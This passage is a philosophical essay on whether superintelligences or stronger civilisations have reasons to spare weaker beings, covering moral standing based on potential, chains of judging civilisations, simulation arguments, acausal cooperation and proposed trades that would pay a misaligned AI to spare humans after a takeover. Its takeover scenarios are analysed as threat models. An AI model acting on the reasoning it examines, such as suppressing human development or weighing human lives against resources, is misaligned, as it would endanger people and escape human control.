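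Timmerman and Fischer object that the account depends too heavily on what counts as flourishing. They imagine Anomaly, a girl with human parents whose large genetic mutation makes her the first member of a new species. She looks human, but her mind will never develop beyond that of an average two-year-old. If the norm for a species determines what counts as flourishing, she can flourish without sophisticated thought. She would then have a lower status than a human child with the same abilities and prospects.

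The account would not count humans as superintelligences in training, either. A human can learn from a superintelligence, but can also live a full human life without becoming one. Humans would therefore be in the same position as the dog, at least if the standard is being a superintelligence's peer. They would do much better under the standard that Jaworska and Tannenbaum use, because ordinary adults already have the sophisticated capacities that infants have only incompletely.

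### When almost anything could become a peer

For a very powerful agent, it matters greatly whether potential includes what a being could become through uplift or only what it could become unaided. Suppose that uplift counts. Timmerman and Fischer point out that if someone invented a treatment that could turn any dog into a person, every dog would have the potential for personhood, even if the inventor never used the treatment. As in Agar's sheep example, a criterion that admits every animal the agent could uplift excludes almost nothing, so it can't help the agent decide whom to protect.

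Uplift of this kind could happen before a superintelligence exists. Arnason argues in *The Moral Status of Cognitively Enhanced Monkeys and Other Novel Beings* that animals genetically modified to have human-like minds are a more likely new kind of being than the artificial ones that dominate the discussion. If researchers learned how to modify monkeys in this way, it would be strange to conclude that every unmodified monkey had therefore gained a person's protections.

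A defender could count a being's potential only if the agent will uplift it, in line with DeGrazia and Millum's proposal to replace potential with expectation. But then the agent could deny any being standing by deciding not to uplift it.

If only unaided development counts, animals have no standing, and neither do people with permanent cognitive disabilities. Humans in general may not have it either, because nobody knows whether they could ever match a superintelligence without its help. And if the superintelligence kept improving faster than humans did, humans would become less likely to catch up, and could lose their standing even as they became wiser and more capable.

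The table compares both versions with Marquis's account, which supplies a reason against killing but does not ask whether anyone will become a peer.

| Weaker party | Standing if only unaided development counts | Standing if uplift counts | Would lose a valuable future if killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Animals | No | Yes, if the agent is able enough | Some, perhaps |
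| Young civilisation | Yes, though perhaps not its present members | Yes | Yes, each member |
| Person who can never rise | No | No | Depends on what makes a future valuable |

If the potential to be uplifted counts, a sheep would have moral standing because an agent could give it a new mind, while a person whose impairment no intervention could remove would have none. Few people who value potential would accept this. Better technology would not solve the problem, since it would give standing to more animals and still exclude anyone it could not change.

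### Blocking a being's development

The trajectory view also gives the strong a way to escape their obligations. If humans have standing only because they could become a superintelligence's peers, the superintelligence could make that impossible and then treat them as it liked. Self-interest may already favour suppressing a future rival when this takes little effort, and the trajectory view would add another incentive, because suppression would also end any obligations to that rival.

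People have used similar reasoning against one another. Several American slave states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, while defenders of slavery claimed that Black people were incapable of learning. The laws helped produce the ignorance that their supporters then cited as a justification.

A defender of the trajectory view can say that blocking someone's development is wrong because the victim still has standing when it happens. But once the victim has no prospects left, the view gives no grounds for objecting to anything done to them.

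To close this loophole, the defender could judge beings by the prospects they would have had if nobody had interfered. In another of Timmerman and Fischer's cases, a scientist edits the genes of a puppy called Briefly so that he will grow into a person, then reverses the edit, and he grows up as a normal dog. Timmerman and Fischer think that his few hours of potential make no difference to his status now. The revised rule gives the same sensible result, because without the scientist he would have been an ordinary dog all along. It would also preserve the standing of humans whose progress a superintelligence had deliberately stopped, assuming that they would otherwise have become its peers.

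But the revised rule fails in another case. Two people could have the same permanent cognitive impairment, one from birth and the other because somebody attacked her as a baby. The rule would give standing only to the second person. The attack is a reason to punish the attacker and compensate the victim, but it can't be why she matters and the other person doesn't.

If standing depends on what beings are like now, such as whether they can suffer or reason, a powerful agent can't lower it just by blocking their development. If a superintelligence stopped human progress, people could still suffer and reason. The superintelligence might sometimes have a good reason to limit what people build, just as governments restrict who may own explosives, but it would have to justify the limits in a way that took their interests into account. Refusing to uplift a being is different, since the ordinary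 kitten in Tooley's example has no claim to the chemical.

### What prospects can still add

Potential can strengthen the case for treating a being well even if it doesn't give the being moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Harman's later view that there is a stronger reason not to harm a baby than a cat because the baby has a cognitively sophisticated life ahead of it. On this view, the two can still have equal moral status, but the harm to the baby is greater because it damages more of what the baby would otherwise have had.

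Prospects can also change what counts as good treatment. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) gives the example of mice engineered to have greater cognitive abilities. Handling that would not bother an ordinary mouse might distress these mice, so people should handle them differently, but this alone does not show that they have a higher moral status. A young civilisation may also need things that a settled one does not, such as room to expand or freedom to make its own mistakes. A stronger agent that already recognised the inhabitants' moral standing would have a reason to find out what they needed and avoid interfering with it.

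A powerful agent would also have a reason to consider people who do not exist yet. If it took all the accessible metal from a planet of farmers, it might not harm anyone for centuries, but it would harm the people who later needed the metal. Once those people exist, they will have moral standing because of their own capacities. The agent can therefore have a duty to leave resources for them without supposing that the farmers matter only as their ancestors.

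A planet of microbes is different, because nothing on it can suffer or reason, and perhaps nothing ever will. Tooley distinguishes a being's right to life from the value of a thing, which may well depend on what the thing could develop into. A planet where intelligent life might appear in four billion years could therefore be worth preserving, as in the explorers conjecture. But an agent that cared only about the value of such planets could strip one of them if it started life on two others. Rights don't allow that kind of trade, so the agent could not justify killing a planet of farmers by promising to create twice as many somewhere else.

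## Would the strong treat the weak well in case someone stronger judges them?

An agent with nothing to fear or gain from the weak may still fear that a stronger agent will find out how it treated them and treat it the same way. If no agent can be sure that it is the strongest, each has a selfish reason to treat weaker beings as it hopes a stronger one will treat it. This reason doesn't depend on what the weak might become, so it could protect even those who can never become powerful, provided the stronger agent cares about them.

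### A chain of civilisations

In an informal version of the argument, posted online, each civilisation in a series discovers a weaker one. The stronger civilisation can be kind, which gives both a payoff of 2, or selfish, which gives it 3 and the weaker one 0. The weaker one can't retaliate, so a civilisation that looks only at this encounter will be selfish. But a still stronger civilisation will later discover it and face the same choice. If all of them are kind, a civilisation in the middle of the chain gets 2 from each of its two encounters, or 4 in total. If all are selfish, it gets 3 from the weaker civilisation and 0 from the stronger one, or 3 in total.

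The civilisations could reach the better result if each were kind to any weaker civilisation that was kind to the one below it, or that had none below it, and exploited any other. Suppose a civilisation believes that a stronger one will arrive with probability p and apply this rule. Kindness is then worth 2 + 2p and selfishness is worth 3, so kindness is at least as good a choice if p is at least one half. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) reports a matching condition for large populations whose members can see one another's reputations. Cooperation is stable there if the weight members give to the future is greater than the helper's loss divided by the benefit of the help, which is also one half with these numbers.

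Here p is the probability that a stronger civilisation arrives, follows the rule and finds out what happened. If the chances of these three things are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, p is 0.504, which is barely enough to make kindness worthwhile. A judge that is kind to everyone doesn't count, because it would treat a selfish civilisation just as well. With a discount factor of 0.95, kindness isn't worthwhile if the judge is more than 13 periods away, even if it is certain to come.

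The threshold of one half depends on the example's numbers. In general, kindness is worthwhile if the civilisation gives up no more than p times what it would lose if a stronger one exploited it. A civilisation with a million star systems gives up very little by leaving one inhabited system alone, but a stronger rival could take all million. If it values every system equally, a one-in-a-million chance of a judge would be enough. Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, in *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation*, find that the threat of losing one's good name restrains people best when exploitation harms the victim a lot and gains the exploiter little. The argument therefore gives the strong a much better reason to leave the weak alone than to share their wealth.

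Universal selfishness is as stable as universal kindness. If every judge exploits whomever it finds, a kind civilisation gets 2 and a selfish one gets 3. The first civilisation to become kind would therefore lose 1 and get nothing back, although the online version predicts that civilisations would move to the kind equilibrium because nearly all of them are better off there. Even if a stronger civilisation is certain to arrive, at least half of all civilisations must follow the rule before a civilisation benefits from following it. If the chance of an arrival is 0.8, the share rises to 62.5 per cent. Civilisations that have never met would find it hard to coordinate such a change.

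### Is anyone at the top?

The argument fails if everybody knows which civilisation is the last and strongest. Suppose it is the tenth. Nobody will judge it, so it exploits the ninth no matter how the ninth treated the eighth. The ninth therefore gains nothing by being kind to the eighth, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker civilisation down to the second. This is the backward induction that destroys cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known final round.

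Some doubt about who is strongest may not prevent this. Suppose civilisations become more confident as they rise, and the eighth puts the chance of a stronger one at only 0.4. The eighth will be selfish, because kindness is worth at most 2.8 to it. If the seventh can predict this, it has no reason to be kind either, even if it is certain that the eighth will arrive. So kindness requires every civilisation in the chain to have enough doubt that it is the strongest, or at least to seem to the one below it to have that doubt. An agent that has explored its whole galaxy and met no equal is the least likely to have such doubts and can do the most harm.

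However, the next agent stronger than a superintelligence might be its own creation. Van Belle uses the word "recurprocity" for the hope that a superior being will treat an agent roughly as that agent treats its inferiors. A superintelligence that treats humans well could hope for similar treatment from the AI that replaces it. Van Belle adds that it should also think ahead to the generations after that. He gives this principle a "high" confidence rating, but gives the same rating to the principle that a superintelligence would put its own needs above those of humans. A superintelligence could follow both if it was willing to take second place to its successor.

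Recurprocity depends on the successor having some reason to copy the example. An AI that can choose its successor's values can make the successor loyal directly, so it doesn't need to set an example, while an AI with no influence over those values gains nothing by setting one. An AI can reasonably hope its example will be copied only between these extremes, where the successor will learn how to treat its predecessors partly from how they treated theirs. Some AI systems might learn this way, but a successor could also study the same history and conclude that each generation treats the last however it likes.

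### Simulators as judges

The possibility of living in a computer simulation could also keep the strongest agent in doubt, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom 2003). He mainly argues that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisation like ours survives to reach a "posthuman" stage with enormous computing power, almost no posthuman civilisation wants to simulate its ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. He thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly evenly among them.

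If people in a simulation can build simulations of their own, reality may have many levels. Those who run a simulation are like gods to its inhabitants, but they may live in a simulation themselves. Only the civilisation at the "basement" level has no simulators, and it can't be sure of this. Bostrom suggests that even this civilisation may therefore have a reason to behave ethically, in case simulators reward or punish it. That would give everyone else more reason to behave well, "in a truly virtuous circle". Simulators could also easily collect evidence, because they could monitor everything that happened.

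He says only that the rewards might "perhaps" depend on moral criteria. Simulators could instead want an accurate history, entertainment or worship, and some might favour the ruthless. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the chain of civilisations, and an agent sees a 60 per cent chance that its simulator will be kind only to the kind and a 20 per cent chance that it will be kind only to the selfish. Kindness then raises the agent's chance of good treatment by 40 percentage points, which is worth 0.8, but the agent gives up 1 to be kind. It will therefore be selfish, even though it thinks a moral judge is three times as likely as an immoral one.

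Bostrom also points out that simulating even one posthuman civilisation might take too much computing power, so simulators might end a simulation when its inhabitants were about to reach that stage. An agent that had already filled a galaxy with computers would then have good evidence that it wasn't in a simulation. As in the chain of civilisations, an agent is likely to become less worried about a stronger judge as it grows, which weakens this reason for restraint.

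A later online proposal tries to deal with both problems. If humans succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their values, they would use a small part of their wealth to simulate worlds in which an AI with other goals has just taken over. Any simulated AI that left its humans alive and free would get ten real planets. An AI that really had taken over couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation. Sparing humans would lose it one planet if its world was real and gain it ten if it wasn't. An AI that cares only about the number of planets it gets should therefore spare them if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is at least one in eleven.

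This gives the judges an understandable motive, since they would be people who wanted others like them to survive. The proposal also requires the AI to bind itself before it can work out whether its world is real. But it works only if humans have a fair chance of building an AI that shares their values, and if enough of them would later give the AI its reward. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible might prefer to fill the ten planets with happy people instead. An AI that could postpone its decision with little loss would also have a reason to investigate first, although the proposal would deny it the reward if it did.

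### Who would punish the exploiter?

Even if a stronger civilisation is sure to arrive, it may not want to punish exploitation. Suppose Civilisation 2 has exploited Civilisation 1, and Civilisation 3 must decide how to treat Civilisation 2. If Civilisation 4 will punish all selfishness, even towards an exploiter, Civilisation 3 gets a payoff of 3 now and nothing later by exploiting Civilisation 2, or 2 now and 2 later by being kind. It therefore chooses to be kind. Civilisation 2 can foresee this, so it expects a total of 5 from exploiting Civilisation 1, compared with 4 from being kind. A rule that punishes all selfishness therefore fails to deter civilisations from exploiting weaker ones.

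The rule has to excuse those who exploit the guilty. The table gives Civilisation 3's total payoff under different rules.

| What Civilisation 4 does | Civilisation 3 exploits the offender | Civilisation 3 spares the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes all selfishness | 3 | 4 |
| Excuses selfishness towards offenders | 5 | 4 |
| Excuses it, and punishes mercy | 5 | 2 |

Researchers met the same problem when studying indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) compares two ways of tracking reputations. Under "image scoring", a person's score rises with each act of help and falls with each refusal, so even someone who refuses to help a cheat loses reputation. Under the economist Robert Sugden's "standing" rule, people lose their good standing only if they refuse to help someone in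 good standing.

The more successful rules in this research resemble standing. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) describes the "leading eight", eight rules under which nearly everyone cooperates and no rare alternative strategy can spread. All eight let a person in good standing refuse to help someone in bad standing without losing that good standing. Under four of them, as under the last rule in the table, a person who does help someone in bad standing loses their own good standing.

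In these models a person punishes by withholding help, whereas in the chain of civilisations the punisher also profits. Bhui and colleagues describe a real example of profitable punishment from Yasawa Island in Fiji, where villagers regularly do communal work. When someone repeatedly fails to contribute, others may steal that person's crops. The village would normally investigate a theft, but not if the victim has a bad reputation. In their model of this custom, people notice thefts from those in good standing, but not when someone passes up a chance to steal. That would suit explorers who leave a living planet alone, since a judge would only have to look for damage and the explorers would not have to prove they had ever been there.

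A threat of punishment is easy to believe when punishing is profitable, but the profit also gives the strong a motive to find others guilty. A civilisation gets 3 for exploiting an innocent neighbour and 5 for exploiting a guilty one, so an exploiter would gain by persuading its own judge that its victims were guilty. Colonial powers often justified conquest by pointing to the cruelty of the people they conquered, and some of that cruelty was real.

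### How much must a judge remember?

People may not even follow the standing rule. Milinski describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues secretly told one player in each of 23 groups never to help. Under the standing rule, the others could justifiably refuse to help that player without harming their own reputations. But when they did, other players refused to help them almost as often as image scoring predicts. The players seem to have expected this, because they made up for refusing the uncooperative player by being more generous to everyone else.

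Milinski's explanation is that the standing rule needs too much information. To know whether a refusal was justified, an observer must know whether the person who was refused help was in bad standing. That depends on whether that person's own earlier refusals were justified, and so on back through the group's history. One missing event can make a case impossible to decide. Missing events matter less under image scoring, because a few of them hardly change the total score of someone who usually helps. A civilisation judging another would have to trace a similar history over perhaps millions of years, from records that the survivors wrote.

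Economists have studied a similar problem in societies that outlive their members. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved that such a society can sustain almost any mutually beneficial arrangement if its members' lives are long enough and overlap for long enough. A young member cooperates to keep the benefits of cooperation for the rest of their life. Those who punish a cheat get their reward from the other members after the cheat has died, so the cheat can't share in it.

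The result shows that cooperation doesn't require anyone to live for ever, but the chain of civilisations doesn't meet its conditions. Each civilisation meets its neighbour only once, and the others have no long period with it in which to reward or punish it. The chain is more like a simple pension system, in which each generation of workers supports the old and relies on the next to do the same. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that even mild limits on what people know about the past prevent such payments if everyone follows a fixed plan. Payments can continue if people partly randomise their choices, but they stop once people's preferences vary slightly at random. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, reached a similar conclusion for certain games in which newcomers see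 only recent events.

These results count heavily against the simple form of the chain argument, which requires civilisations to know a lot about one another's pasts. Simulators with complete records would not have this problem. A shared record that nobody could forge might also solve it, but the strong would have to let somebody else keep the archive.

### Whom would the judge protect?

The argument doesn't determine which weaker beings count. A judge might care about every sentient being, every being that can reason, or only possible peers. Any of these rules could be stable if enough powerful agents followed it, and each would protect different beings.

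| Weaker party | Judge cares about all sentient beings | Judge cares about beings that reason | Judge cares about possible peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Animals | Yes | Mostly no | Only if uplift counts |
| Young civilisation | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a whole |
| Person who can never rise | Yes | Perhaps not | No |

The trajectory view is the last of these rules, and nothing in the argument favours it over the others. A selfish agent would prefer the narrowest rule that still includes itself, because being kind to anyone else requires it to give something up. A civilisation with starships, for instance, might be happy with a rule that protected only civilisations with starships.

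Uncertainty about the judge gives the civilisation some reason to be more generous. Suppose it already spares beings that can reason, sparing animals too would lower its payoff by a further 0.4, and being exploited by a judge would lower it by 2. It should spare animals if it sees at least a 20 per cent chance that the judge would exploit it for not doing so. If the chance is lower, it would do better to take the risk. This still wouldn't give animals moral standing, because the civilisation would be sparing them only for its own safety.

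Either of these rules could be bad for humans. A judge that cares about all sentient beings would count humans among those it protects, but would also hold their treatment of farm animals against them. If the judge followed one of the four stricter rules, a superintelligence that spared humans could lose its own good standing. A judge that cares only about possible peers might ignore the animals, but it might ignore humans too. Van Belle thinks a superior being would probably make finer moral distinctions than humans do, and so might judge individuals separately from their species. People who had treated animals well might then escape the blame, but infants would have had no chance to earn a record.

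A judge might not consider how humans treated the weak. Van Belle's example scorecard for humanity rates how much humans helped to bring about superintelligence. Humans get their highest mark for the money they have invested, and a lower one for their philosophical reflection on how they might coexist with AI. He says a fuller scorecard would include how humans treat other species.

### A cosmic host

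The argument would be stronger if powerful agents shared norms and others could find out what these were. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft in outline form, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, such as advanced civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. He gives several independent reasons. For example, humans might be in a simulation, or the universe might be so large that it must contain many advanced civilisations. Host members could share norms because advanced minds develop similar values, because they deal with one another directly, or because each adjusts its choices to what it predicts others will do, even without contact.

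Bostrom thinks humans would have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. For example, someone in a shared sleeping compartment may have a moral reason to leave the window open if all the other passengers want that, even if they are strong enough to close it. He also asks why humans should trust their own moral judgement over that of beings who surpass them in almost every other kind of knowledge. He recommends humility, and says humans should aim to build a superintelligence that respects the host's norms.

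Bostrom's best reasons for believing in a host give little support to the belief in a judge. An infinite universe almost certainly contains stronger civilisations, but nearly all of them are too far away to reward or punish anyone here. Within the observable universe, the part that matters most for an encounter, he says that other civilisations are far from certain and perhaps not even likely. He also accepts that some prudential reasons for following moral norms may depend on uncertainties that a better-informed humanity would no longer have.

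According to a 2026 online critique of the draft, its argument depends on a series of five assumptions. Advanced minds must be rational in some recognisable sense, and at least some must be able to coordinate over vast distances. They must have stable preferences about the universe as a whole. Some of these preferences must give humans a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent.

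The critic's doubts about coordination are especially relevant to the weak. Messages between stars take years or millennia, so most dealings would in effect happen only once. A civilisation can check what its neighbour does at their shared border, but not deep inside the neighbour's territory, where most of the beings in the neighbour's power would live. Many advanced civilisations might have no interest in judging anyone, because they prefer to hide, keep to themselves or lie dormant until the universe is cooler and computing is more efficient. The critic adds that a rule which holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it is domination, not a norm. In a chain where each civilisation is much stronger than the last, most rules would be of this kind.

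The critic suggests that rational and cooperative civilisations might share some norms anyway, including giving some moral weight to every being whose interests matter morally and prioritising the prevention of extreme suffering. These norms would protect nearly all the weak. But the critic assumes agents that already want to cooperate and care about what happens across the universe, so the suggestion can't show that selfish agents would adopt the same norms.

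Bostrom says little about what the norms require. He lists several ways host members might share influence, including one vote per person, one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of free energy, and more votes for the more powerful. A planet of farmers might have a real say in its future if votes were allocated by person, but would have almost none if they were allocated by energy. In the second case, a civilisation that took the farmers' planet might be complying fully with cosmic norms.

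## Can correlated choices or binding commitments give the weak something to trade?

A judge has to find out what the strong did before it can reward or punish them. Some decision theorists think that agents who reason in similar ways can have a selfish reason to cooperate even if they never meet or hear of one another. If so, a weak agent might have something to offer the strong that doesn't depend on its own strength.

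### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

Suppose two near-copies of the same person play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the same payoffs as the two civilisations earlier. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The copies can't communicate, and each cares only about their own payoff. They differ only in trivial ways, such as one having forgotten a childhood memory.

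Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. Neither player can affect the other's choice, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses. So a player who follows this theory defects, the near-copy almost certainly does the same, and each gets 1.

Evidential decision theory ranks each action by the payoff an agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. If near-copies make the same choice 90 per cent of the time, a cooperator can expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and a defector can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Cooperation is better whenever the chance that they choose alike is above five in seven.

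An agent following functional decision theory treats its choice as the output of a procedure that may be running in several places, and picks the output that would have the best results. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma use the same procedure, they will both cooperate or both defect, so the procedure should output cooperation.

The last two theories can disagree when a choice and an outcome are correlated for some other reason. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, evidential decision theory recommends against smoking because smoking is evidence of having the gene. Functional decision theory gives no reason to abstain, since nobody's genes depend on how they decide. None of the three theories recommends kindness for its own sake, and all three would recommend defecting if the other player were a rock with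 the word "cooperate" painted on it.

Philosophers disagree about which decision theory is right. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a visible thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if it foresaw that the player would take the box alone. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) reports that in one survey about 30 per cent of professional philosophers would take both, as causal decision theory advises, and about 20 per cent would take only the closed box.

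Even a causal decision theorist would sometimes bind itself to cooperate. If it knew that somebody would copy it tonight and make it play against the copies tomorrow, a binding commitment today would cause it and its copies to cooperate. But it has no such reason to cooperate with agents who already exist, however similar they are.

### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed in 1983 that cooperation is the rational choice among people who know that they all reason equally well, an idea he called "superrationality". In Oesterheld's version of his example, 20 strangers each receive a letter. Each can either cooperate, which adds $2 to every other participant's payment, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. If all of them cooperate, each gets $38, and if all defect, each gets $5. Hofstadter argued that if good reasoning leads one participant to cooperate, it will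 lead the others to cooperate too, just as they would all get the same result from a long division.

Real agents are rarely that similar, and Oesterheld calculates how much similarity cooperation needs. Suppose each of two agents can either give the other a benefit b or keep a smaller benefit c. Cooperating is worthwhile, in evidential terms, if

b × [P(other cooperates | I cooperate) − P(other cooperates | I defect)] > c.

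If their choices match 80 per cent of the time, the bracket is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so b must be at least five-thirds of c. If one agent's cooperation makes the other's only one percentage point more likely, b must be more than a hundred times c.

Knowing what others will do can also destroy the correlation. In Oesterheld's example, a postal worker who predicts the replies almost perfectly tells a participant that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The participant's own choice is then no longer evidence about theirs, so defecting is better. A superintelligence could be in the same position with humans, because it could observe what they had done instead of inferring it from its own choice. Oesterheld adds in *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs* that designed minds may correlate with humans less than other evolved minds do. He still thinks humans should try to cooperate with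 AIs, because an AI will probably think about superrationality before it knows how humans behave, and should then commit itself to cooperating.

Suppose the AI's choices do correlate with humans' choices, and no one else is involved. The left side of the formula is the benefit, b, multiplied by the strength of the correlation. If humans are powerless, b is zero, so even a perfect correlation gives the AI nothing in return for its help. A deal between two parties therefore requires that they reason similarly and that each can help the other.

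### Cooperation without repayment

Oesterheld argues that a larger group can include the powerless. If the universe is vast enough, or there are many universes, there are probably agents elsewhere who reason much as humans do but have different goals. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering, and little suffering remains where they live. They could improve their world by 1 by their own standards, or create a society full of art and science that distant agents would value at 100. Some of those agents face the opposite choice because their worlds are full of art but still contain a lot of easily preventable suffering. Because they all reason alike, each one who helps with the others' goals gets evidence that the others are doing the same. This idea later became known as evidential cooperation in large worlds.

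In such a group, the agents one helps need not be able to return the help. Oesterheld illustrates this with a ladder of participants, each of whom can keep $2 or give $5 to the next person down. Participants cannot repay the person above them and do not know their own position. Giving is worthwhile if it makes the person above at least 40 percentage points more likely to give, or about 44 if there is a 10 per cent chance that no one is above.

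He applies this to a civilisation that finds a far more primitive one and could destroy it for its resources. The primitive civilisation has nothing to offer, but if the stronger one's choice correlates closely enough with the choices of even stronger civilisations, it has a reason to spare the primitive one. Unlike a chain of judges, this doesn't depend on anyone observing what happened or punishing anyone.

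The argument does require participants to be unsure who is strongest. If they know their positions, the first has no one above it and keeps the $2, and by backward induction no one else gives either, as in the chain of judges. Oesterheld's remedy is for agents to follow whatever policy would have seemed best before they learned their position. Decision theorists call such agents "updateless". A superintelligence that had explored its galaxy and met no equal would have to be updateless to act on this argument, and it isn't clear that anyone would build it that way or that it would choose to become so.

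The ladder also leaves out anyone who does not reason superrationally. Oesterheld says that cooperators can exclude such beings at no risk, because each cooperator knows the exclusion will never apply to itself. Animals, infants and people whose impairments prevent this kind of reasoning are therefore not members of the group in their own right. They get help only if some cooperator wants it for them, so their standing is borrowed in Christopher Morris's sense. Oesterheld, for instance, mostly cares about the welfare of sentient beings, so anyone cooperating with people like him would have a reason to treat animals better.

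How outsiders fare depends on what the cooperators want. In another of Oesterheld's examples, 20 sadists play Hofstadter's game, with hours to torture a slave as the prize. If they are superrational, they cooperate, and the slave suffers more as a result. A being that benefits from this kind of cooperation has not necessarily gained moral standing, since the cooperators may help it only to further their own goals.

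The trajectory view gets little support here, because a being qualifies by how it reasons now, not by how powerful it will become. A young civilisation whose philosophers had worked out superrationality would qualify even if it would never leave its planet.

### Payment from worlds where humans prevail

A being's prospects matter more in a trade between possible worlds. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, no one knows whether humans or AI will end up in control. If humans do, they could use some of their resources for whatever the AI would have wanted, on condition that it would have spared humans had it ended up in control.

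Suppose humans prevail in 10 per cent of worlds and would give such an AI 1 per cent of the resources there. The AI prevails in the other 90 per cent and gives humans a share x. Averaged over all the worlds, it receives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of a world's resources and gives up 0.9x. It gains only if x is less than 0.001/0.9, or about 0.11 per cent. In general, if humans prevail in a share h of worlds and pay a share s, the AI gains only if

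x < sh/(1 − h).

With s still at 1 per cent, the limit is 1 per cent if humans prevail in half of all worlds, and about 0.01 per cent if they prevail in one world in a hundred. The reachable universe contains so many stars that even 0.01 per cent of it would be far more than humans need to survive.

The limit assumes that the AI has linear values, meaning that twice the resources are worth twice as much to it. If humans had linear values too, they would have no reason to trade, because they would give up 0.001 of a world on average and get back at most the same. Humans gain from the trade because surviving is worth far more to them than the last 1 per cent of a universe they already control. The offer of ten planets to simulated AIs comes from Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), which treats it as essentially the same kind of trade. Matolcsi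 would give up the planets because he does not want his friends and their children to die.

An AI that mainly wants to keep existing might accept terms even more favorable to humans, since it would lose little by giving up resources in the worlds it controls. But an AI that cares only about its own world would gain nothing from anything humans gave it in other worlds.

The AI must also be willing to keep its side of the trade after it knows that it has won. Oesterheld discusses a bet that raises the same difficulty. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor asks the player for $100. On heads, it pays the player $10,000, but only if the player would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100. An AI that has taken over is in the same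 position as the player after tails. If the worlds where humans won really exist somewhere, and the AI cares about them, its choice might still be linked to a real reward. If those worlds were only possibilities, the AI would keep its side only if it were updateless, meaning that it follows the policy that looked best before it learned the outcome.

Each side must also predict the other correctly. Humans who had prevailed would need to work out which AIs might have defeated them, what those AIs wanted and which of them would have shown mercy. Humans could allow for many possible goals by dividing what they give in return among those goals. If there were a hundred equally likely goals, an AI with one of them would get a hundredth of the total, but it would also prevail in only a hundredth as many worlds, so the limit on x would stay the same. Humans would waste only what they devoted to goals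 that no AI would have had, or to AIs that would have killed everyone.

The remaining assumption is that the humans' policy is credible. In the debate under Matolcsi's post, the commenter Wei Dai argued that people today cannot bind their successors, just as an adult will ignore a childhood vow to spend all their future money on comic books. Matolcsi answered that the adult would probably honour the vow if it concerned only a hundred-millionth of their money. Wei Dai doubted this, because future people with linear values would have a use for everything they owned. If the AI thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that humans would follow the policy, the limit in the example falls from 0.11 to about 0.06 per cent.

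### How many worlds would humans win?

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares raised a more serious problem in the same debate. Someone who gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of surviving may be unsure about a fact that is the same in nearly every world, such as how hard it is to align an AI. If alignment is too hard for present-day humans, they might survive in so few worlds, perhaps one in 2⁷⁵, that the survivors couldn't secure a single star for the losers even by trading away everything they had.

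Matolcsi replied that if the chance of success were that small, nothing anyone did today could noticeably improve it, and Soares would have no reason to work on AI safety. Soares explained that he had been thinking of worlds that separate from this one very late. Worlds that separated fifty years ago vary much more, because different people were born in them. Including worlds that separated earlier adds more winners, but those winners have less in common with the losers and have more of them to rescue. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares conceded part of the dispute, accepting that an AI should be willing to take such an offer from sufficiently convincing simulators, who might be another species.

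Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* likewise lists compensation from others, including aliens and agents the AI can never meet, as one reason a misaligned AI might keep humans alive. It also says that killing many people might make a takeover easier. Compensating the AI later would not help those people, although Matolcsi would reduce its reward for every human it killed.

This trade is the best case so far for the idea that a being's potential protects it. Humans have something to offer only because they do become powerful in some worlds. The AI can't escape the bargain by blocking human development, because the humans who would reward it live in worlds it doesn't control. But the protection depends on how likely humans were to prevail before the contest was decided, so they could keep it even after losing all their prospects in this world.

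Animals do not prevail in any world, so h is zero and the AI gains nothing by sparing them. The same is true of a person who can never rise, if we consider that person alone. Humans who prevailed could reward the AI for sparing both, and most would presumably insist on including every human being, but they might not insist on including animals. Under Matolcsi's terms, for example, the AI earns its reward by leaving humans alive and free. A young civilisation that was certain to rise if left alone would be in a good position to trade, but only if the AI cared about worlds in which it had never found that civilisation or had been too weak to conquer it.

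### The hitchhiker and the driver

Humans also have some power in this world before a superintelligence exists, because they can decide whether to build it. A thought experiment derived from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how they might use that power. A hitchhiker is stranded in the desert without money. A selfish driver who is good at reading people will take him to town only if the hitchhiker will withdraw $100 there and hand it over. Nobody can make him pay once he arrives.

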